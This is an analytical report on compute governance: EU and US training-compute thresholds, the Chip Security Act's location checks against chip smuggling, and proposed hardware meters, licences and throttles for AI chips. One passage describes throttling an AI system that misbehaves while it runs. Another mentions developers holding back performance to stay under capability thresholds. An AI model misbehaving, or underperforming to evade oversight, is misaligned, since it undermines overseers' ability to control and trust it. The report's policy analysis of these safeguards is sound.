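The compute used for reinforcement learning after pre-training, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, does count toward the threshold. But a modest amount can change a model a great deal. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, its first widely used reasoning model, with roughly 5% as many chip-hours as it had used to train V3. Laboratories have since used much more compute for this stage, which should make the count more informative again. However, the formula 6 × *P* × *D* does not fit this stage, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts.

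The computation a model uses when it answers does not count toward the threshold, because it happens after deployment. Companies sell the same model at several levels of effort, and the higher levels solve harder problems. If this computation could replace training as readily as it did in Andy Jones's experiments with Hex, a developer with enough chips to generate long answers could train a model well below the 10²⁵ threshold that competes with models above it. Such a model would at least be expensive to use, which would limit the damage a small group could do with it.

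Algorithms also improve from year to year, which reduces the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that this amount fell about sixfold a year. The paper placed models and tests on one scale of ability and difficulty, so that models could be compared even if they had not taken the same test. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, B's results allowed A to be compared with C. The estimate came from comparing how much training compute each level of ability had required at different times.

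At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the Act, could be matched with 5 × 10²² three years later. The older estimate from image recognition, a factor of 2.5 a year, would give about 6 × 10²³. Both calculations extrapolate a long way from an average, and some improvements work only in large models. But even at the slower rate, training a model as capable as a 2023 frontier model would now take far less compute than the threshold.

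### The 10²⁶ lines in the United States

American rules have used a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, from September 2025, defines a frontier model by the same 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and New York's RAISE Act also uses that number. The American texts count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, whereas the EU counts only the latter. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's computing cost exceeded $5 million.

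The best evidence so far on where to set the threshold comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026 by Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that the figure includes reinforcement learning and that the news is bad for any international agreement that relies on monitoring computing power.

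Kaplan's statement suggests that most of that year's Claude models fell outside California's definition of a frontier model, though Anthropic's largest models may have used more compute, and one company's figures may not be typical. SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety report when they release a frontier model, so Anthropic would be publishing reports for the models outside that definition by choice. Some of the law's other duties apply to the whole company if it has trained at least one model above the threshold. The EU's lower threshold probably covers most of that year's Claude models, but Kaplan's statement does not show whether any used fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

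### Attempts to change the EU number

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and may add tests and other indicators. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. This process is much quicker than amending a law, and quicker than the two-year wait that the American Overwatch bill proposed for its chip limits.

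So far the Commission has not used the power. In January 2025 France asked it to revise the threshold by that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July Germany had joined in. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), both governments wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

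LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to the other criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ in the coming months. The EU amended other parts of the Act that summer, but the official text from 27 July still has the original threshold. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control among the subjects its scientific advisers discussed in November, but not the threshold.

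The delay is partly bureaucratic, but the Act also lists two developments, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, that might require changing the threshold in opposite directions. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because cheaper operations let more companies exceed it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations.

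Whether the EU should raise the threshold depends on what the threshold is for. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that it is meant to capture the most advanced models. If that is its only purpose, it should rise as the frontier advances, which supports France and Germany's argument. However, a model that can help someone attack a power grid does not become safer because its competitors improve. American officials made the mistake of assuming otherwise about supercomputers in the 1990s. Kaplan's figures are a reason not to raise the threshold to 10²⁶, because doing so would exclude some frontier models along with the ordinary ones.

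### Tests, budgets and moving thresholds

Regulators could instead measure capability directly. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, commissioned by the EU, includes a proposal to combine test scores in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, would find the weighted combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between models. A model above a set combined score would count as having high-impact capabilities. In the same series, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes adding safety tests, so that evidence of either capability or safety could be relevant.

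Capability tests would have caught DeepSeek-V3 whatever its architecture. They also reflect gains from reinforcement learning and, if the examiner allows long answers, from the computation spent producing them. But nobody can test a model before it is trained. Ho and colleagues point out that most benchmarks stop distinguishing between good models within months or years, and their common scale helps only if someone keeps adding harder tests. A developer might also hold back a model's performance to stay below a capability threshold; the equivalent for a training-compute threshold would be falsifying records.

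In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, a model's error in predicting text, and cross each limit only when they can monitor their models well enough. Loss falls when an algorithm improves, even if compute stays the same, so using it avoids the main weakness of counting operations. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warned that pre-training loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. V3 and R1 would score the same. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text for the numbers to be comparable.

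Regulators could base a rule on the developer instead of the model. California reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is easy to audit and doesn't depend on a model's architecture, and such a rule spares universities and start-ups. It would probably not have covered DeepSeek, which had little revenue when it released V3.

A limit on spending per model would have missed V3 as well, since DeepSeek valued its training run at $5.6 million, or $2 per chip-hour. At that price, 10²⁵ operations on H100s running at half their peak speed would cost about $11 million. A fixed sum buys more operations as chips improve, so a dollar limit would keep pace with hardware without revision, though not with algorithms. A limit on a company's total research budget would be harder to avoid, because it would also include failed experiments and earlier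 models.

Lawmakers could also require revisions to the threshold at fixed intervals. Under California's SB 53, a state agency is to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, though the legislature would still have to pass them. The EU could go further and tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. This would solve the problem of too many notifications but would exempt increasingly capable models as the record rose.

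### A cheap first filter

Defenders of the threshold accept most of these criticisms but argue that it serves only to identify which models deserve a closer look. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present, because it combines model size and data in a number that developers can estimate easily. They can estimate it before training, but can test the finished model only afterwards. The Act also lets providers contest a classification they consider wrong and lets the Commission designate models that the threshold misses.

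This is a good defence of having a threshold, and it explains why a low one is better than a high one. If the threshold catches an ordinary model, the company has to argue against the classification and meet the duties in the meantime, which is a real but limited burden for a small developer. A dangerous model below the threshold might get no attention at all. That error is also harder to correct, because a provider has good reason to contest a classification but none to volunteer for one. Officials would have to notice a model like V3 themselves, usually after its release, and if the model is open, anyone could have downloaded the weights by then.

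Even for models above it, the threshold works only if the reported compute figures are accurate. In November 2026, several non-profit groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. Their letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), asks the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute. An inspector would need to know how many chips a company used, for how long, how heavily and for what work. Without the company's own logs, the inspector might be unable to tell a training run below the threshold, at 8 × 10²⁴ operations, from one above it, at 1.2 × 10²⁵.

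## Location checks in exported chips: the Chip Security Act

Export thresholds determine which chips a company may sell to which countries, but once a chip is abroad, the US government has little idea where it goes. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exporters to keep checking where their chips are. When lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, the bill required the product itself to include a way of verifying the chip's location. By March 2026, they had loosened the wording enough that an exporter might comply by sending someone to count servers.

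### The evidence of smuggling

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling the company's AI chips into China (The Wire China, *To Track or Not to Track*). On 3 December 2026, he acknowledged to a Senate committee that people are smuggling in computers that contain the chips, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

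Much of the evidence of smuggling during this period came from criminal investigations. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The smugglers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. Wccftech, a hardware news site, has reported allegations of a $2.5 billion scheme that involved the server maker Supermicro and used fake servers as cover. US officials are also investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, over suspected smuggling.

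In a 2025 report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, their combined TPP would be about 2.2 billion, nearly as much as that of the million or so H20s that Nvidia sold legally that year. Smuggling may therefore have roughly doubled the computing power that China got from Nvidia in 2024 or added very little, and this uncertainty is itself a reason to track chips.

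The incentive to smuggle is also growing. Former official Chris McGuire estimates that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027, according to FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the bill.

### From a location function to a choice of mechanisms

Eight House members from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, 2025). One was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who had designed several chips. Earlier that month, he had told Reuters that he wanted rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill covered tracking but left startup blocking for later study.

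Its main requirement changed several times over the following ten months.

| Version | Deadline after enactment | What exported chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | 180 days | To be "outfitted with" mechanisms that implement location verification |
| July 2025 draft | One year | To be "secured by" mechanisms that implement location verification |
| August 2025 | One year | To be secured by a mechanism that permits location verification |
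| March 2026, House Foreign Affairs Committee | One year | To be secured by a mechanism that enables reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |

A tracked edit in the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) changes "outfitted with" to "secured by". The change is important because a company can only outfit a chip with something that is in the chip or runs on it, whereas a guard or an auditor can secure a chip from outside. The March 2026 version went further and dropped location verification from the main requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version's definition of a chip security mechanism, which can be software, firmware, hardware or a "physical security mechanism". The definition covers periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved address.

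Lawmakers had thus turned a required function into something close to a technology-neutral rule. The secretary of commerce decides which mechanism to require. According to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, companies would choose their own methods. The secretary could presumably allow this. At first, however, the required mechanism must verify diversion "to the maximum extent practicable" using techniques that are already feasible on the day the act becomes law, which excludes any feature that would need a new chip.

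The bill takes its definition of covered chips from the export rules. According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation, the original bill covered chips above the TPP and performance-density limits, computers that contain such chips, and any successor categories. If the Commerce Department changes its thresholds, the list of chips that need tracking changes too. The original categories also included at least one gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090. Because the rule would apply to exports to any foreign country, it would have covered even cards imported by a shop in Paris.

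Lawmakers also rewrote the duty to report problems. The 2025 text, in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), required a licence holder to tell the government about "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with, so a company without such information had nothing to report. If the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, the March 2026 version would require the company to report this after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. This rule is much stronger because it would cover chips that stop responding, and a smuggler's obvious first step is to disconnect the chip.

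An amendment text of 28 June from the US House of Representatives (2026) kept the one-year deadline and the test of reliable verification. In July, lawmakers moved to add the bill to the annual defence bill, together with the AI Overwatch Act and a third measure on chipmaking equipment. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, the three measures gained momentum in the autumn after reports that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman and the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December.

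The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text five days later. Shepardson and Freifeld describe its chip-security provisions as new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Faisal, writing a few days before the release, expected "location tracking or inventory monitoring". These accounts suggest that the choice between electronic checks and audits survived, though negotiators may have changed other details of the March version. Neither chamber had voted on the text when it was released, so the provisions were not law.

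### How a ping limits where a chip can be

The electronic method that most supporters have in mind measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It needs a trusted server in a known place and a chip that holds a secret key. The manufacturer puts the key in the chip and publishes a matching public key, which others can use to check the chip's signatures but not to produce them. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to check that the chip signed that number. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare an answer in advance.

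A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes *T* milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 200*T* kilometres there and back, so the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

*d* ≤ 100 × *T* kilometres

The real distance is usually well below this limit, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign.

Suppose the trusted server is in Singapore and the chip's approved home is a data centre in Johor, the neighbouring Malaysian state. If the chip's reply arrives over fibre after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. It is therefore not in China, since Hainan, China's southern island province, is about 2,000 kilometres away and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds over fibre. A radio link carries signals 50% faster than fibre, but that would only raise the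 limit to 300 kilometres.

The same reply does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, since Singapore and part of Indonesia also lie within 200 kilometres. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites Fist, a former engineer, as saying that the method works at the level of countries. That is roughly right for large countries and borders far from the server, but less so around Singapore. The timing is also tighter closer to China. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China. Replies to several servers help, because the chip must be where all their circles overlap.

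A slow reply is inconclusive. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometres of Singapore. That range includes much of China, but the chip could also be in Johor, with a congested network delaying the reply. The exporter would have to try again, use a nearer server or send an inspector.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to make the chip appear farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive faster than physics allows. Relaying messages through a computer in Johor to a chip in China would not help, because the challenge would still have to travel to China and back. The smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and give it to a machine in Johor, which could then answer on its own. Software that estimates a chip's position from typical delays, instead of calculating its maximum possible distance, would be easier to fool because added delay can shift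 the estimate.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, or about a third of a millisecond of signal delay. At that accuracy, it would not reliably show that someone had moved a chip from an approved data centre to an unapproved one across town. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, described the more modest goal of knowing "what country it goes to".

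Location checks don't show who is using a chip or what model it is running. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and a location check would correctly place them in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has separately restricted exports since November to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. These restrictions depend on data centres and exporters investigating their customers, much as banks do, rather than on the chip's design.

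### Claims about feasibility

Foster said from the start that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts told Reuters they agreed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that, according to two sources, Google's parent, Alphabet, tracks its own TPUs in a similar way to guard against theft. However, Alphabet controls both the chips and the buildings, so its success is weak evidence that tracking would work when a chip's holder wants to hide it.

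Researchers have also built prototypes. The Washington Examiner article reports a demonstration of delay-based location on H100s, which use an existing security feature to prove their identity to a remote computer. If the report is right, a chip needs no new circuits for the check, only software and a network of trusted servers.

The industry was much less confident in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called the requirement "potentially infeasible". Trade associations argued in a letter that the technology was untested and should first be "validated at a global deployment scale". The CAIS Action Fund, a lobby group that supports the bill, called this a catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at global scale without deploying it. It also pointed out that Nvidia had already described software-based location verification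 as "technically feasible to develop".

According to a summary by Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Foster the tracking requirements in his bill were technically doable. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and so not a neutral witness to a private conversation, but the account fits what Nvidia did next.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The tool, introduced in 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It relies on server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*,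 describes it as free and open source. Nvidia had marketed it in May as a way for customers to see all their chips on one map, monitor their condition and check cryptographically that nobody had altered them.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, far more than a prototype would, but only about a tenth of Nvidia's estimated H20 sales in 2024. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no starting date, did not list the covered models and did not say what would happen to a customer that refused. It also reports that Nvidia supports attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about itself, only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100 demonstrations suggest that older chips could do something similar, but they do not show that a manufacturer could support the feature on every such chip in customers' hands.

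Nvidia also has a simple means of enforcement, because its customers want more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Nvidia was acting under heavy political pressure, three days before Huang's testimony, and it can drop a voluntary programme when the pressure ends. Still, a firm is unlikely to impose on its customers a tool it considers infeasible.

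The trade group's claim is easier to defend as a claim about reliability than about possibility. If a million chips were tracked and one in a thousand failed its daily check because of a network fault or a badly configured firewall, there would be 1,000 false alarms a day. The March 2026 version gives companies time to sort out such cases before reporting them, but somebody would still have to investigate them, and a few hundred smuggled chips could easily go unnoticed among the false alarms. Running the system on 100,000 chips should show how common false alarms are, but Nvidia has not published the figure.

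### Security and trust abroad

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, a Washington policy group, argues that the bill would create new vulnerabilities in American chips, and compares it to Clipper, which also served the government rather than the buyer. The group also doubts that location checks would work reliably at scale.

The comparison is weaker on the technical side, because Clipper gave outsiders a way to read private calls, while a chip that answers a ping reveals roughly where it is and that it holds a certain key. CAIS Action Fund adds that AI chips already report their temperature and power consumption, so adding location would take little technical change. That is a fair reply for an ordinary commercial data centre, but not for a bank or defence ministry that keeps its computers off the internet so that nothing can report to the outside. For these customers, CAIS Action Fund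 points to on-site audits, which the bill allows as an alternative. This would be a reasonable compromise, but also an obvious route for smugglers, who could claim to need an offline site and then face occasional inspections instead of daily checks.

China's reaction suggests that foreign customers may suspect that a chip that reports its location can also be switched off by its maker. In July 2025, the White House's AI plan recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips. About a week later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the US government had just agreed to let Nvidia sell again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and mentioned remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and its chief security officer published a statement opposing back doors and kill switches.

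The summons is weak evidence that tracking caused lost sales, because nothing in the bill applied to the H20s then on sale and the Chinese government had its own reasons to steer buyers towards Huawei. But it shows how easily a foreign government can use even a proposed tracking rule against American products. The fear of tracking also had some basis, since press reports the following month described how US officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers. China objected again in July 2026, when lawmakers moved the three chip measures into the defence bill, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

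Nvidia now has less Chinese business to lose. Faisal reports that it has stopped selling the H200 to China and has told investors to expect no revenue from there, although less advanced products still brought in $2.4 billion in its latest quarter. Trust matters more in countries that legally buy large numbers of American chips, where governments might wonder what else a tracked chip could report.

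For these buyers, the realistic alternative to tracking may be stricter licensing. The November rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the risk of diversion is higher there, with exceptions for US-owned companies. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that such rules risked "vilifying an entire region" and slowed down customers who had already passed background checks. He was happy to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. A location check is less intrusive than a refusal, and honest customers may well prefer it if officials approve tracked chips faster, but the March 2026 version of the Act does not appear to promise faster approval.

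### Inspections and deadlines

Rehman, who wants a stricter law, makes two criticisms of the March 2026 version. The first is that audits only have to be "periodic". If a company knows when inspectors are coming, it can move or borrow equipment beforehand. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by also making visits at short notice. The fake servers in the Supermicro allegations illustrate a related problem, which is that an auditor who only counts boxes or reads labels may count empty boxes. Requiring each chip to sign a challenge prevents that mistake, since a fake has no key. Inspections and electronic checks therefore work better together, but the bill treats them as alternatives.

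The other criticism is that the bill is slow. If the president signs it this month, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to require basic mechanisms and set up the reporting system. The original bill allowed 180 days for both. The department will have until December 2028 to finish a study of enhanced mechanisms and up to two more years to require any it considers appropriate, so these might not arrive until the end of 2030. Under the original text, the study was due in one year and the secretary had to impose the mechanisms found appropriate, whereas under the March version the secretary "may" impose them.

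These dates are upper limits, as Rehman acknowledges, and the department could move faster. The long second stage is easier to defend than the first. Even OpenAI's fast Jalapeño project needs about three and a half years to reach volume production, so a feature that requires new circuits could hardly be in wide use much before 2030. A year seems generous for the basic mechanisms, because they are limited to techniques that already exist, and Nvidia is running one of them on 100,000 chips.

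Smugglers can also use older chips. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so an H100 that has been in a Malaysian data centre since 2023 needs no location mechanism until its owner moves it, and a smuggler would ignore the requirement then. The bill does not make owners install software on chips they already have. Nvidia can require its customers to do so, but only while they still want something from the company.

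## Proposals for meters, licences and off-switches inside AI chips

The first stage of the Chip Security Act would let the government learn, at most, where a chip is. Several researchers want chips that also measure how much work they do, or that stop working when they lack permission. Engineers call such features hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a licensing scheme made up of a meter that tracks use, a licence that permits a certain amount, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip once the licence runs out. This licence is a small signed file that the chip reads, not an export licence.

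Intel already does something similar with its On Demand programme, in which customers pay for licences that unlock functions already present in a processor. A government scheme would be harder to build, because it would have to work even when owners try to bypass it.

### Security blocks spread over the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an accelerator. Each block acts as a dead man's switch, performing a simple but necessary task, such as routing data, only while it has permission. Petrie prefers this to a shutdown command because nobody can reliably send a command to a chip offline in an unknown, shielded building.

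Every block stores a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits, then raises the allowance. Each operation subtracts one from the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops and the chip's results become useless. Licences can't be reused because the random number changes, and the block holds no secret key to steal.

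A compact circuit for checking signatures needs fewer than 9,000 logic gates, at about four transistors each, so Petrie allows just under 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers 40,000 tight once designers add protection against tampering. But even blocks five times as large would use only 2.5%, so space is probably not the main obstacle.

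The large number of blocks is meant to reverse the defender's usual disadvantage in computer security. To use a chip without a licence, someone would have to defeat most of its blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits, then do the same on the next chip. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, a more modest goal than making any single chip impossible to unlock.

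### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which puts the control outside the accelerator. The accelerator is sealed in an enclosure with a second, smaller chip called a guarantee processor. All data going in or out passes through this processor, which can record what the accelerator did and sign statements about it. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work, which develops an idea from the researcher David Dalrymple.

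The enclosure can be tamper-evident, so an inspector can see if someone has opened it, or it can respond to tampering by wiping its secret keys and even permanently disabling the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for checking past use. A promise about future use needs an enclosure that responds to tampering, because an owner who no longer minded being caught could break a tamper-evident seal and keep using the accelerator.

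FlexHEG could give EU inspectors proof of figures they now have to take on trust. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁴ operations to a model. Their guarantee processors attach signed receipts to the intermediate results, and another guarantee processor adds up the receipts to get 9 × 10²⁴. The developer can then show a signed statement that the total was below 10²⁵ without revealing the exact number. A company could also prove that it had not secretly trained a large model by producing receipts showing that other work used the full capacity of its data centre. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge an open problem with computation done before its results reach the chips, for instance to produce training data, though they expect it to be solvable.

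The rules would be written in software. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the idea, calls for "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers without retooling the hardware". Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might need a firmware update every three months to keep running. The power to change the rules could belong to the owner alone, to a group of states, or to anyone in between.

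In Dalrymple's original version, the chip would enforce the rules by itself and report nothing. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible. A chip cannot observe what its user intends, nobody yet knows how to define many safety properties precisely enough to check them automatically, and trusting a device that much would be hard to justify without years of experience with it. They therefore expect owners to share some information with the authorities, and inspectors to examine early versions in person.

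Petrie and Aarne aim to add no more than 1 or 2% to costs in ordinary conditions, or 5% if regulation demands it. To save time, a company other than the chipmaker could build the guarantee processor into a replacement network card, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the cluster. Amazon already puts its own network cards in servers that use Nvidia's chips.

### Counters that chips already have

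The cheapest design adds little hardware, because an H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, its memory accesses and the data it sends over its links. Ansari describes a proposal from the think tank RAND to adapt these counters and add a limit that depends on a licence. In a related RAND scheme, a chip whose licence had expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance.

Engineers built the counters for debugging, and software can access them, so Ansari rates this approach the weakest of the three against a determined owner. Ansari would use it for domestic regulation, where cloud companies mostly cooperate, and reserve sealed guarantee processors for agreements between states. A counter also records only how much work a chip did, not which model the work was for.

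### Slowing a chip by degrees

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) describes a throttle with many settings between full speed and off. Ma and Forzani worry about an AI system that misbehaves while running with its owner's permission. Slowing the system would give people time to investigate, and other programs on the same chip could keep running.

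One proposal restricts the chip's internal memory instead of its arithmetic. Researchers tested it in a simulation of Nvidia's A100, using calculations of the same shapes as those in DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 and Mixtral. Making the L2 cache, a fast memory shared by the whole chip, respond eight times more slowly cut the speed of writing an answer by 80% but the speed of processing a prompt by only 3%. Cutting the usable part of the cache to an eighth slowed prompt processing by 80% and answer writing by 3%. Two limits on how much data the chip's memories could deliver at once each cut prompt-processing speed by roughly two-thirds.

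Each control needs at most about 10,700 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. The slowest control takes full effect after about 80,000 clock cycles. That is 57 microseconds at the A100's speed, though the paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently because of a unit error. Most of the six programs unrelated to language models slowed down far less than language models did, but one that relied heavily on a restricted memory also slowed down substantially.

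These results come from a simulated 2020 chip, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current chips. Ma and Forzani also leave open who would operate the throttle and how anyone would detect the misbehaviour, which may well be the harder part.

### Twenty mechanisms and how ready they are

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, surveyed proposals of this kind in April 2026 and sorted them into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari gave some mechanisms more than one grade, depending on the version.

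| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' usage records, power monitoring, inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip meters, FlexHEG, off-switches, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model |
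| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs, limits on links built into chips |

A government can do much of what it needs to regulate its own companies with the mechanisms in the top row. Rival states cannot rely on each other's cloud companies for honest records, so a treaty would depend much more on meters, FlexHEG, proofs of training and off-switches, all in the third row. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are the least mature. Inspections are the important exception, because they suit a treaty and need no new technology.

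The grades are one person's reading of published research, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than they have disclosed. Software can also move up the scale quickly. Ansari rated software location checks as near-term, and by the end of November Nvidia's version was already in large-scale use. No mechanism that needs new circuits has advanced as quickly.

Ansari advises lawmakers to fund the missing research rather than pass laws that assume it has succeeded. The Chip Security Act's first stage follows this advice by allowing only techniques that are already feasible.

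### How long new circuits take to spread

*Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024), which popularised the idea of putting policy into hardware, estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms fully, and that the new chips would then take about four more years to become widespread. On this timeline, which Ansari adopts, mechanisms begun in January 2027 would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Governments can impose such features because chipmaking is concentrated in a few countries. Ansari guesses that this concentration could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones, which leaves little time to spare.

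Petrie and Aarne calculate a similar range, 3.7 to 7.9 years, in a different way. They add the one to four years needed to put the circuits in all the leading designs to the 2.7 to 3.9 years needed for new chips to displace old ones in frontier development. The second estimate depends on rapid growth in installed computing power. If it doubles every ten months, the chips that existed at the start make up about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. If growth slows, displacing the old chips takes longer.

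Both estimates count from when chipmakers begin serious work. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. A year later, according to Ansari, nobody had manufactured FlexHEG or the security blocks, although a FlexHEG prototype that measures power consumption exists. Versions that need only new firmware could be ready within months, according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a post on a forecasting blog, but they would offer weak security.

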